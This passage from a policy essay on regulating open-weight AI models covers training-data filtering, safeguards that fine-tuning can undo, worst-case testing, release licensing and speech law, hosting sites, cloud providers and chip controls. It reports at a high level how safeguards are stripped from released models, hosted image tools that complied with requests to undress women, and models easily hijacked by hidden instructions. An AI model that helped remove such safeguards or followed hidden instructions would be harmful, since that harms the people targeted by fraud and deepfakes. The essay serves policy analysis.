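Suppression helped more in larger models, though it also somewhat reduced the models' knowledge of biology. But by the formula used earlier for fine-tuning, even the largest number in the table comes to only about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, or roughly half a minute on one data-center chip.

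These results look much worse for filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical articles well before it can answer hard questions about medicine. In the longer attacks, the suppressed models remained worse at medical questions than models with filtering alone. Neither study shows what would happen in a model with a trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models would need more extensive filtering.

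Researchers are also trying to make removal more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering whole documents throws away good text along with bad. Their method removes individual words or parts of words instead. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine unwanted knowledge to one part of the network and then delete that part, but the largest model it covers has only 254 million parameters.

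### What filtering can't remove

Users can give a filtered model the information it lacks. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is a fair reply for a single fact, but a weaker one for a model that can search hundreds of papers and work out how their methods fit together.

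Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for entire fields of science but not for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, was ineffective even for its intended subject. Hacking may be even harder to filter out, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. A developer that removed this skill might end up with a poor programming assistant, and programmers would use another model.

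Filtering training data would not protect the pensioner, because a model needs only good English and some knowledge of banks to write a convincing fake bank letter, and no developer would remove either. To limit sexual deepfakes, a developer can leave sexual images out of the training data, but the small add-ons on Civitai show how easily someone can put a missing subject back.

Developers already filter data for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Such statements give a regulator little information. The errors and costs of filtering listed in the *International AI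 Safety Report 2026* are also a reason to test the finished model rather than prescribe a filter.

### Safeguards that resist removal

Developers can also try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Some methods try to erase knowledge after training, and others disrupt the model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. These methods have a poor record. In the *DETER* study, a widely used erasure method made the largest model only about 1.5 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone did, while suppression during training made it 20 times as hard.

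Combining methods helps. In *Deep Ignorance*, models with disrupted processing resisted using a dangerous passage even when the researchers supplied it, while the filtered models did not. Still, no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make undoing safeguards expensive.

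Making safeguards expensive to remove deters misuse less than it seems to, because only one person has to pay. Suppose it costs $50,000 to strip a model's safeguards. Few fraudsters would spend that much, but if one person does and publishes the modified model, 10,000 others get it free. A safeguard therefore has to defeat the most capable person who is willing to share the result. A weaker safeguard still helps against catastrophic misuse if the few people able to remove it want to keep their work secret.

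### Testing the worst version

Since strangers will alter the model, the developer learns little about the danger by testing the version it plans to publish. The developer can instead alter the model as a skilled criminal might and test the result. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. They fine-tuned it on biological threat tasks, with a web browser so that it could look up what it had not learned. They also fine-tuned it on competition puzzles that involve breaking into practice computer systems.

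The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. The altered model was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These results are much stronger evidence than a count of refused questions, and a regulator could ask other developers for the same kind of evidence.

But a worst-case test finds only the worst that the testers manage to produce. Someone may find a better method a year later, and cheap techniques can greatly improve a finished model's abilities, as Davidson, Denain and colleagues found in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). A regulator could allow for this by requiring a margin, so that a model just below the danger level would not pass. It could also retest popular models every year. A bad result would come too late to recall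 the weights, but the regulator could still warn banks, software companies and laboratories.

OpenAI also judged its own model by its own standard, and it had a commercial interest in the result. Outside testers would be more credible, but whoever holds the altered version has to keep it secure, because a criminal would want it.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI used a different kind of staged release in 2019. It published its early language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and watched for misuse before releasing the largest.

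To see what a delay might achieve, suppose a model has a 10% chance of some dangerous ability that the tests missed, and each month of hosted use has a 30% chance of revealing it if it exists. If nothing has appeared after six months, the chance that the ability exists has fallen to about 1.3%:

0.1 × 0.7^6 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7^6) ≈ 0.013

Delaying the release of weights would help less with abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, unless the developer lets hosted customers fine-tune the model under supervision. A compulsory six-month wait could also set open models back, more than doubling their average four-month lag behind closed models.

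### A license triggered by test results

Under a release license, a developer whose model did badly on such tests would need official approval to publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues argue for something close to this, with openness that depends on demonstrated safety. They note that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Federal policy has tended to exclude open-weight models. The Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently did not cover them, partly because of a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, according to Tech Policy Press. Early review matters most for these models because their developers can't withdraw them once they are released. Of the bills before Congress in December, only MONITOR would create a full licensing system.

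In July Anthropic proposed compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls a capability-based threshold the right structure, but adds that AI companies should not set it alone. Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome. It has never released an open-weight model, and it did not sign an industry letter against limits on such models, though OpenAI and Google eventually did (Masnick, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, 2026).

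Any licensing regulator would also make mistakes. Suppose developers submit 50 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and the tests catch 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly fail 5% of the others. The regulator would block an average of 1.8 dangerous models and 2.4 safe ones each year, so most of its refusals would be wrong. It would also approve a dangerous model about once every five years. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do and how much the public loses when a safe one stays private.

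### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, such a license might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", where the government forbids publication in advance. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish encryption software online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the rule was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

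Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights are mainly instructions for a machine, and nobody can read a trillion of them. Another essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that language models model expressive activity and have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". Salib takes a middle position on AI output, arguing that it is not protected speech in itself, but that the First Amendment gives some protection to tools that help people speak or listen, as it does to loudspeakers.

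A license would be harder to defend if courts treated weights as pure speech than if they treated them as a tool. For pure speech, the government would have to show a compelling interest and prove that no less restrictive measure would work. A challenger could propose testing without a power to block release, or better defenses elsewhere, as less restrictive measures. For a tool, the government would need only an important interest and a license that fits it reasonably closely. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* expects limits on hazardous models to pass this easier test, since courts have repeatedly upheld similar limits on source code. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is less optimistic and thinks the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulation.

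Congress can act before it is settled whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen, and carry the burden of proof. Later cases added that officials need clear standards. Under these rules, an AI regulator would have to publish its tests and pass marks in advance, meet a deadline, and persuade a judge that a model is dangerous.

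These protections would make the license fairer but weaker. A regulator with too few testers might miss the deadline, and the developer could then publish weights that nobody can recall.

### The case against licensing releases

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that even a neutral license would favor closed models if approval depended on control over misuse, because only a company that keeps its model on its own servers can promise to monitor customers and suspend accounts. The best models would then all be closed, and hospitals, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent them from a few firms. These users could not inspect the models, adapt them freely or be sure their data stayed private.

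On this view, restrictions also need solid evidence of harm, because the loss to ordinary users is certain. AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. The test results and attacks of 2026 have considerably weakened that claim for hacking. It remains more plausible for biology, where the evidence is still mostly about models' knowledge.

Restricting models can also hurt defenders. Security professionals sometimes need to reproduce an attack on a system they have permission to test, and Mishcon de Reya reports that hosted models regularly refuse to help. During the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the defenders were using commercial models with restricted hacking abilities, while OpenAI had relaxed the restrictions on the models that attacked them. A license that kept capable weights private would make defenders more dependent on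 restricted hosted models.

The government could also use the power to refuse a license for purposes other than safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it was hard to tell whether the government's June action against Anthropic was a safety measure or an attempt to hurt a company it disliked. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the administration's system as licensing in practice. In October the administration had still not published the framework for that system, and a developer can't easily challenge a refusal without seeing the rules behind it.

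Keeping weights closed may only delay the danger, since capable models tend to spread through theft, imitation or releases from abroad. Mishcon de Reya would rather build systems that stay secure even when attackers have the same tools. But delay helps more with some dangers than others. Given an extra year, a software company can use the newest closed models to find and fix flaws in its code. The extra year would do less for people whose faces appear in deepfakes, because they have no comparable flaws to fix.

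The two sides disagree mainly about what should follow a bad test result, and less about testing itself. AI Frontiers would accept requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government testers and document the decision to publish. A developer could still release a model that did badly in the evaluation, and officials would get only a warning. The smallest step beyond that would be to let the government block release, but only if it proved in court, by a fixed deadline, that an altered version of the model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

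## Can model hosts and cloud providers be made responsible?

After a developer publishes a model, most people who use it still depend on other businesses. They download the file from a hosting site, rent a server to run it, or pay a company that runs it for them. There are far fewer of these businesses than users, and they keep some control after the developer has lost it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that debates about open models often overlook these businesses.

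| Business | What it can see | What it can stop | Where users can go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | Files, descriptions, uploaders and download counts | Downloads from its own pages | Other hosts, archives, file sharing |
| Inference company, which runs open models for customers | Every request and answer | Any request or customer | A rival, or their own hardware |
| Cloud provider | Who pays and how much computing they use | The account | A careless or foreign provider, or a home computer |
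| App store | An app's description, and what it does when tested | Installation on most phones | Websites |
| Payment company | Who gets paid, and roughly for what | Card payments | Cryptocurrency, free services |
| Chip maker | The first buyer | Sales, and some uses if it builds controls into the chip | Older or resold chips |

### How much these businesses control

A few sites dominate hosting. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced that the chip maker had agreed to buy the site for $12.9 billion. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites for image generators tailored to purposes that the sites' rules forbid or restrict, mostly sexual images and copies of copyrighted characters. It found 23,947, counting each version and copy separately. Civitai had 45% of them, and an archive that collects models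 from other sites had 35%.

The computers that run the models are more scattered. Judging by network type, rented servers made up at most 44% of the machines in the SentinelLABS scan, and perhaps only a quarter. These shares are a poor guide to use, because one rented server can answer thousands of people and the scan missed most private machines. Nobody knows what share of open-model use runs on rented hardware.

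The share of use that relies on cloud providers probably depends on the type of model. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a common image generator needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a popular video generator needs 24. Mistral Large 4, a language model, needs about 500. Duties on cloud providers would therefore have the most effect on the largest language models and the least on sexual deepfakes, which people can make on a good home computer.

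### What happened after Civitai's ban

Civitai hosted most of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. In May 2025 it lost its card processor and announced it would pause card payments from May 23 (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That week it also banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). The Oxford Internet Institute expected the ban to remove all 35,000 deepfake models in its study (*Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*).

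Users had already begun to save copies of the banned models, and they moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that July. If those were most of the copies they saved, about one in seven of the 35,000 models survived. Another site, Tensor.Art, then restricted the same kind of content, also under pressure from payment companies (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*). For a while, the models' makers were running out of easy places to host them.

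By early 2026, people could use an archive site to download models that the original host had deleted. Cui and colleagues spent 41 days tracking a message board where people request sexual images of real people, and identified 24,105 AI-generated images and videos. Of the sexual models that members shared, 98.7% came through a single archive site. The original host had deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once. Wang and colleagues found a much lower share of deleted models, 12%, in the archive they studied, but they counted a wider range of models, including many that the original hosts still allow.

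The archive in Wang and colleagues' study grew suddenly on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its safety rules and a month before it banned models of real people. Just under half of the models they found from that month, across all eight sites, entered the archive that day. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers were moving to a more tolerant site. But the archive only lists copies from elsewhere, so a bulk backup by a few volunteers seems at least as likely. Civitai also gained almost as many new models of this kind in May (446) as in April (451).

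Many models survived, but nobody measured whether people made fewer images. The ban may also matter less as the technology changes. It covered models of particular people, which need a set of photographs, but newer tools can undress or animate someone from a single photograph. This may be why 56% of the images and videos on the message board showed people who were not celebrities.

The archive stores many of its files on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 424 accounts. A regulator could use this concentration, because Hugging Face could make many of the copies unavailable by reviewing those accounts.

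### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, but it has relied heavily on others to report it. In July 2025 a news site sent it a list of deepfake models, one of which had been online for almost five months. The company removed some but left the main uploaders' accounts open, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

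Hugging Face also lets people run models on its own servers, through web tools called Spaces. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) tested the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces. Seven complied when given an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain request to undress her. Only 3% of the tools in the audit had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

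The case for making a host responsible is stronger when it runs a model for users than when it only stores the file. Partnership on AI points out that a host that runs models can monitor their use much as an app maker can. A letter on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face how it reviewed Spaces, the apps it hosts, before they went public. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and the national media regulator.

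Inference companies can also check requests. Wang and colleagues found that one such company offered 3,928 of the models in their study, more than a third of which it had taken from the archive. The company could stop running any of these models at any time.

Hacking models are harder to judge. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In October the company took down one that its maker advertised for "offensive cyber", but left similar ones online. Its rules forbid models designed for attacks, but a model without safeguards is not necessarily designed for any particular use.

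A rule based on how a model is advertised is easy to evade, because the uploader can change the description. App stores have the same problem. Apple and Google have begun to remove apps advertised for undressing people, but *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) found that ordinary-looking face-swap apps can often do it too. Testing what a tool does works better for undressing, which has few legitimate uses. It would help less with hacking, since a security company may want the same model as a criminal.

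### The duty to take images down

The Take It Down Act made publishing sexual deepfakes a crime and requires websites to remove them. Since May 19, 2026, sites that mainly carry users' content have had 48 hours to remove a sexual image after a valid request from the person shown, and they must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can penalize sites that don't comply.

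The duty covers images, so Hugging Face would have to delete a sample picture from a model's page, but apparently not the model file, which can produce thousands more. The duty also starts only when a victim complains. Cui and colleagues found that images of ordinary people rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so many victims probably never learn of them.

Congress could extend the duty to models that someone has built to make sexual images of a particular person. The main objection is that hosts would remove too much. The Act already protects sites that delete lawful images in good faith, but sites that keep unlawful ones risk a penalty, so deleting is safer. Automated checks also make mistakes. When Wang and colleagues compared their AI classifier with human reviewers, about 12% of its "harmful" labels were wrong. They had used keywords to preselect suspicious models, so the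 share of wrong labels would probably be higher across all 3 million models on Hugging Face.

This objection applies most strongly to payment companies, because no law specifies what they should cut off and no court reviews their decisions. Their pressure worked on Civitai, and the game store Itch.io later faced the same pressure. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes the damage to artists who had harmed nobody. A better rule would let payment companies act against a site only after a regulator or court had found a violation, with a right of appeal.

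### Tracing copies and altered models

A host that deletes a model has to recognize it when someone uploads it again. Exact copies are easy to recognize because a computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a file's contents, and identical files always have the same hash. Wang and colleagues propose that hosts share the hashes of models they remove. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so anyone can evade this check in seconds.

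Tracing an altered model means comparing its weights with those of other models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so two models with a common origin stay much more alike than unrelated ones. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues built a statistical test on this similarity, applied it to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models, and correctly identified every related pair. The test works even after extensive fine-tuning, but it needs both sets of weights and can't detect a model that someone trained from scratch on another model's answers.

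Investigators usually have only the harmful picture or letter to work from. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector that ranks the models most likely to have made an image. They left out photographs in which AI had changed only the clothing, because the detector often classifies these as real. For text, Partnership on AI reported in 2024 that no robust method of marking a model's output existed. A correct match can help a host enforce its rules, or show which developer's model a modifier started from, but it can't show which of the many people who downloaded the model used it to cause the harm.

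### Checking who rents the computers

The man who defrauded the pensioner rented servers, so his cloud provider had an account and a payment record for him. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and the proposal appears never to have become binding.

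The reporting duty would have missed most modifiers anyway. At $3 per chip per hour, the fine-tuning job described earlier costs under $100 and looks like ordinary student work. Identity checks are more useful because they apply to jobs of any size and give police a name to start from, though criminals can use stolen identities or a provider in a country that doesn't require checks.

Companies also need to prepare before they can check users. When the Commerce Department's June letter barred foreigners from Mythos and Fable without a license, Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality and shut off both models worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

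The objection about surveillance applies much more to reading customers' data than to knowing their names. A hospital that rents a server to keep patient records away from AI companies would lose that benefit if the cloud provider had to scan its requests. A law could require providers to verify who pays, keep account records for a fixed period, and act on evidence of a crime, without letting them inspect what customers run. Such a law would make it harder for a customer to offend again, though it would do little to prevent a first offense.

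### Ohio's fertilizer certificates

Ohio certifies the people who handle fertilizer, a risky product, instead of granting permits for each use. Under a 2014 law, anyone who spreads fertilizer on more than 50 acres of commercial crops must take a few hours of training and keep records. A farmer who hires a certified company to spread it doesn't need a certificate, so one company's training can cover many farms. Fertilizer dealers around western Lake Erie, where phosphorus feeds toxic algae, can also volunteer for a program in which outside auditors check their advice to farmers.

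Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of either program. Phosphorus levels in the Maumee River, the lake's main source of phosphorus, continued to rise and fall mostly with the rain. The clearest improvement came in 2019, when fields were too wet to plant and farmers applied about 62% less phosphorus than usual. Tian Guo and colleagues (2021) estimated that the river then carried 29% less dissolved phosphorus than expected from its flow. Using less fertilizer evidently helps within months, but a certificate helps only if it changes how much fertilizer people spread, or when and where they spread it.

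A certificate for inference companies would have the same limitation if it required only staff training and paperwork. It would do more if certified companies had to test each model and offer only those that passed.

### Control through the chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people to places where nobody is watching. It cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% of whom knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. The behavior of employees who want a convenient chatbot is poor evidence of how criminals would behave, but the survey supports offering hospitals and small firms cheap access to supervised cloud services.

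The paper's main proposal is to build the supervision into AI chips. A tamper-resistant part of the chip would measure what the chip does and sign a record that its owner can't forge, a process called attestation. The paper suggests three rules to start with:

- Chips would record every training run above a set amount of computing.
- The most capable models would run only on approved machines, so that nobody could secretly copy them.
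- Chips would report regularly that they were following the rules, and would lose some of their abilities if they didn't.

The chips could carry a license that expires unless someone renews it, so they would not need a constant internet connection. Existing chips are a bigger problem, because even if owners retired a fifth of them each year, about a third would still be running after five years (0.8^5). The paper compares this gradual replacement to the phaseout of leaded gasoline, which also took years but worked because new products met the stricter standard.

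The proposal suits large data centers better than scattered users. The first rule would miss the removal of a model's safeguards unless the threshold were low enough to record every student's project. The second rule would work only if the weights could not run anywhere else, and such a model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. A signed record also wouldn't show whether a letter came from a bank or only imitated one that did.

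### Does making misuse harder reduce it?

The strongest reply to all these objections is that many people who misuse AI won't go to much trouble to do it. A teenager who would use a website to make a fake nude of a classmate in two minutes may not buy a graphics card and learn to install a model. Suppose 1,000 people would use such a site, and 800 of them give up when it closes. The number of people causing harm falls by 80% if none of the 800 finds another way. If 200 of those 800 get someone else to make the picture, 400 people still cause harm, and the reduction is 60%.

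On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, most people who ask for images can't make them, and a small group of skilled members does it for them. One of these members produced 780 items. This weakens the effect of removing models, but it also gives police a short list of people to look for. People can also get around removals by using commercial undressing services, some of which charge as little as 6 cents an image. Hosts therefore can't do much alone if app stores, payment companies and inference companies continue to serve these businesses.

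None of this would stop someone planning a catastrophic attack, who needs only one copy of a capable model and can spend weeks finding it.

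## What can one country do about weights released in another?

People can download open weights released in any country, and many of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that evaluators placed it third among all model families, open or closed, on several broader measures. If an American regulator had stopped a US company from publishing a similar model that month, anyone who wanted one could have downloaded K3 instead.

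An American or European license might not bind the companies that are the main source of open-weight models. The EU's AI Act partly deals with this by covering any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, and the Commission can fine it or order the model off the European market. That threat matters much more to Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, than to a start-up with no European customers.

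### Fertilizer from far upstream

States on the Gulf of Mexico have a similar problem with farms in the Midwest. Rain carries nitrogen from the fields into the Mississippi, and the river carries it to the Gulf, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and decompose, they use up the oxygen near the seabed, and fish and shrimp leave. The size of the resulting dead zone depends mainly on how much nitrogen the river brings in May, according to LSU's *2026 ‘Dead Zone’ May Remain Three Times Larger than the Goal* (2026).

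Louisiana can't order an Iowa farmer to use less fertilizer. Federal law gives it some protection from pollution by upstream factories and sewage plants, because the Supreme Court held in *Arkansas v. Oklahoma* (1992) that EPA can require their permits to comply with a downstream state's water quality standards. Most farms need no permit, so EPA can't use one to impose that condition on them.

Instead, federal agencies and 12 states along the river belong to a task force formed in 1997. In 2001 it set a goal of shrinking the zone to a five-year average of 5,000 square kilometers (about 1,930 square miles) by 2015, and it later moved the deadline to 2035. Each state writes its own plan for reducing nutrients, and the plans rely mostly on farmers who volunteer.

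The small zone in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence that the plans are working. It covered only 1,332 square miles, the second-smallest area in 40 years of measurement, according to NOAA (2026), the US ocean agency. But NOAA had forecast 7,027 square miles, based mainly on the river's flow and nutrient runoff. GCOOS's *2026 Dead Zone Report* (2026) notes that a tropical storm came before the survey, and storms mix oxygen back into deep water. The five-year average is still 3,745 square miles, almost twice the goal, according to Marine Technology News (2026), so the other four years must have averaged about 4,350.

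Countries are in a worse position than Louisiana because no agency has authority over both the United States and China. They also have more to lose from cutting off the supply, since American companies get cheap, capable models from China, while Louisiana gets no benefit from Iowa's runoff.

### Bans on foreign models

The easiest place for a government to ban a model is on its own computers. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove any they have. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems.

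The case for such an order is reasonable. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites government tests in which DeepSeek's models were far easier than American ones for outsiders to hijack with hidden instructions. The order protects the agencies that obey it, but it doesn't stop criminals from running DeepSeek at home or private companies from using the models. Microsoft had already offered DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers, as Tao (2026) pointed out in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

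The US government has considered going further. In 2025 the Commerce Department weighed adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, and in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes a listing as an effective ban on using the models without a license. That may overstate the effect of a listing, which restricts what Americans send to a company, because someone who downloads a public file sends the company nothing. Sanctions could cover more, but the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials". TikTok used that exemption in 2020 to persuade a court to block a ban, and a company that hosts model weights would probably try the same argument.

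Congress could pass a clearer ban on hosting Chinese models or running them on American clouds. Officials would then have to decide what counts as Chinese. Lawfare reports that the many models derived from Qwen include one from Rio de Janeiro's city government. Tests that compare two models' weights could establish that ancestry, but officials would still have to judge whether a Brazilian city's model should be illegal in the United States. The ban would also mostly restrict law-abiding businesses, because thousands of copies can survive on other sites, as they did after Civitai's ban.

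### The dispute of July 2026

This argument intensified after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. A week later, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models. On July 24 a group of companies responded to the talk of restrictions with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open weights to the open-source software that began in the 1980s and now supports most of the internet, as well as many military and scientific systems. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM and Hugging Face, and OpenAI joined a few days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*.

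Anthropic published its own position instead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He proposed controlling exports of powerful AI chips, preventing large-scale copying of American models, and requiring safety tests of every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. Anthropic's larger worry is that authoritarian governments will use powerful models for war and repression. The company considers open release irrelevant to that danger, since the worst case might be a model trained in secret for the Chinese military.

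The critics were not convinced that this differed much from a ban. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt, for example, pointed out that the company publishes no weights itself. Whether it amounts to a ban depends largely on the test models must pass. Every open-weight model would fail a test that required safeguards nobody can remove, but many should pass one that assessed the worst altered version of the model.

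Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic's closed models compete with free ones, and Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face, sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

Testing is the only one of Anthropic's three proposals that deals directly with a model about to be released. British and American testers showed with K3 that officials can examine a Chinese model before its weights come out. They couldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights, but a law could bar American hosting sites and cloud companies from offering any model above some level of ability until it passed the tests. The same tests would then apply to models from any country, but only where users depend on those businesses.

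### Fewer chips

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate because they can't be copied like files and few companies make the best ones.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 it added a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration withdrew that May. The administration relaxed some limits in December, and in March 2026 members of Congress responded with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would put tracking technology in exported chips, according to the newsletter AI Central.

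According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), these controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese founders put their country roughly two years behind because of its shortage of computing power. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a lag of about four months between open and closed models. The founders may have been describing computing capacity more than finished models, and they have a reason to stress the shortage when they ask for money.

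A single model doesn't need an enormous number of chips. The trillion-parameter model described earlier, which took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, would occupy 2,000 recent chips for about 52 days:

3.6 × 10^24 ÷ (2,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 4.5 million seconds

Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a shortage slows them down, but it is much less likely to prevent a particular release.

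The shortage may also make Chinese companies more willing to publish. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that limited chips make it hard to serve users and train the next model at the same time. A company that publishes its weights lets users supply the computing power. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, adds that the restrictions pushed developers towards efficiency and larger user bases, and that many kept their models open to attract users. Chip controls could therefore make foreign models somewhat weaker and more likely to be open. That is a good trade for someone worried about the Chinese military, but less clearly so for someone worried about fraud, because a fraudster doesn't need the best model.

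The 2025 licensing system also tried to control weights directly, and created a worse incentive. It covered the most advanced closed models but exempted models with published weights because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts, the Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that countries with restricted access to American technology would have reason to turn to open models. A developer could also escape the control by publishing its weights.

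### Stopping imitation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights. At $50 per million tokens, 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $500,000, far less than the cost of developing a leading model.

This kind of imitation is hard to catch when the requests are spread across many accounts. A company will notice if one account asks for 10 million answers, but if 10,000 accounts ask for 1,000 each, each looks like an ordinary customer. Identity checks and limits on new accounts help. Comparing records across companies would also help, because a careful imitator can spread its questions among several. According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading American companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on this.

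The open letter warns against treating distillation as theft. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, and researchers use distillation too. CEPA reports that the signatories want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for actual misappropriation, and that they rejected the accusation that K3 was built on stolen material. Breach of a company's terms of use is a clearer claim than theft, but a Chinese developer with no American assets has little to fear from it.

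It isn't clear how much of K3's ability came from distillation, so it is hard to say how far behind Moonshot would be without it. Distillation can only bring an imitator close to a model that already exists. Better enforcement would therefore lengthen the time between a closed American model and an open foreign one with similar abilities, but it would not affect models already released.

### Better open models at home

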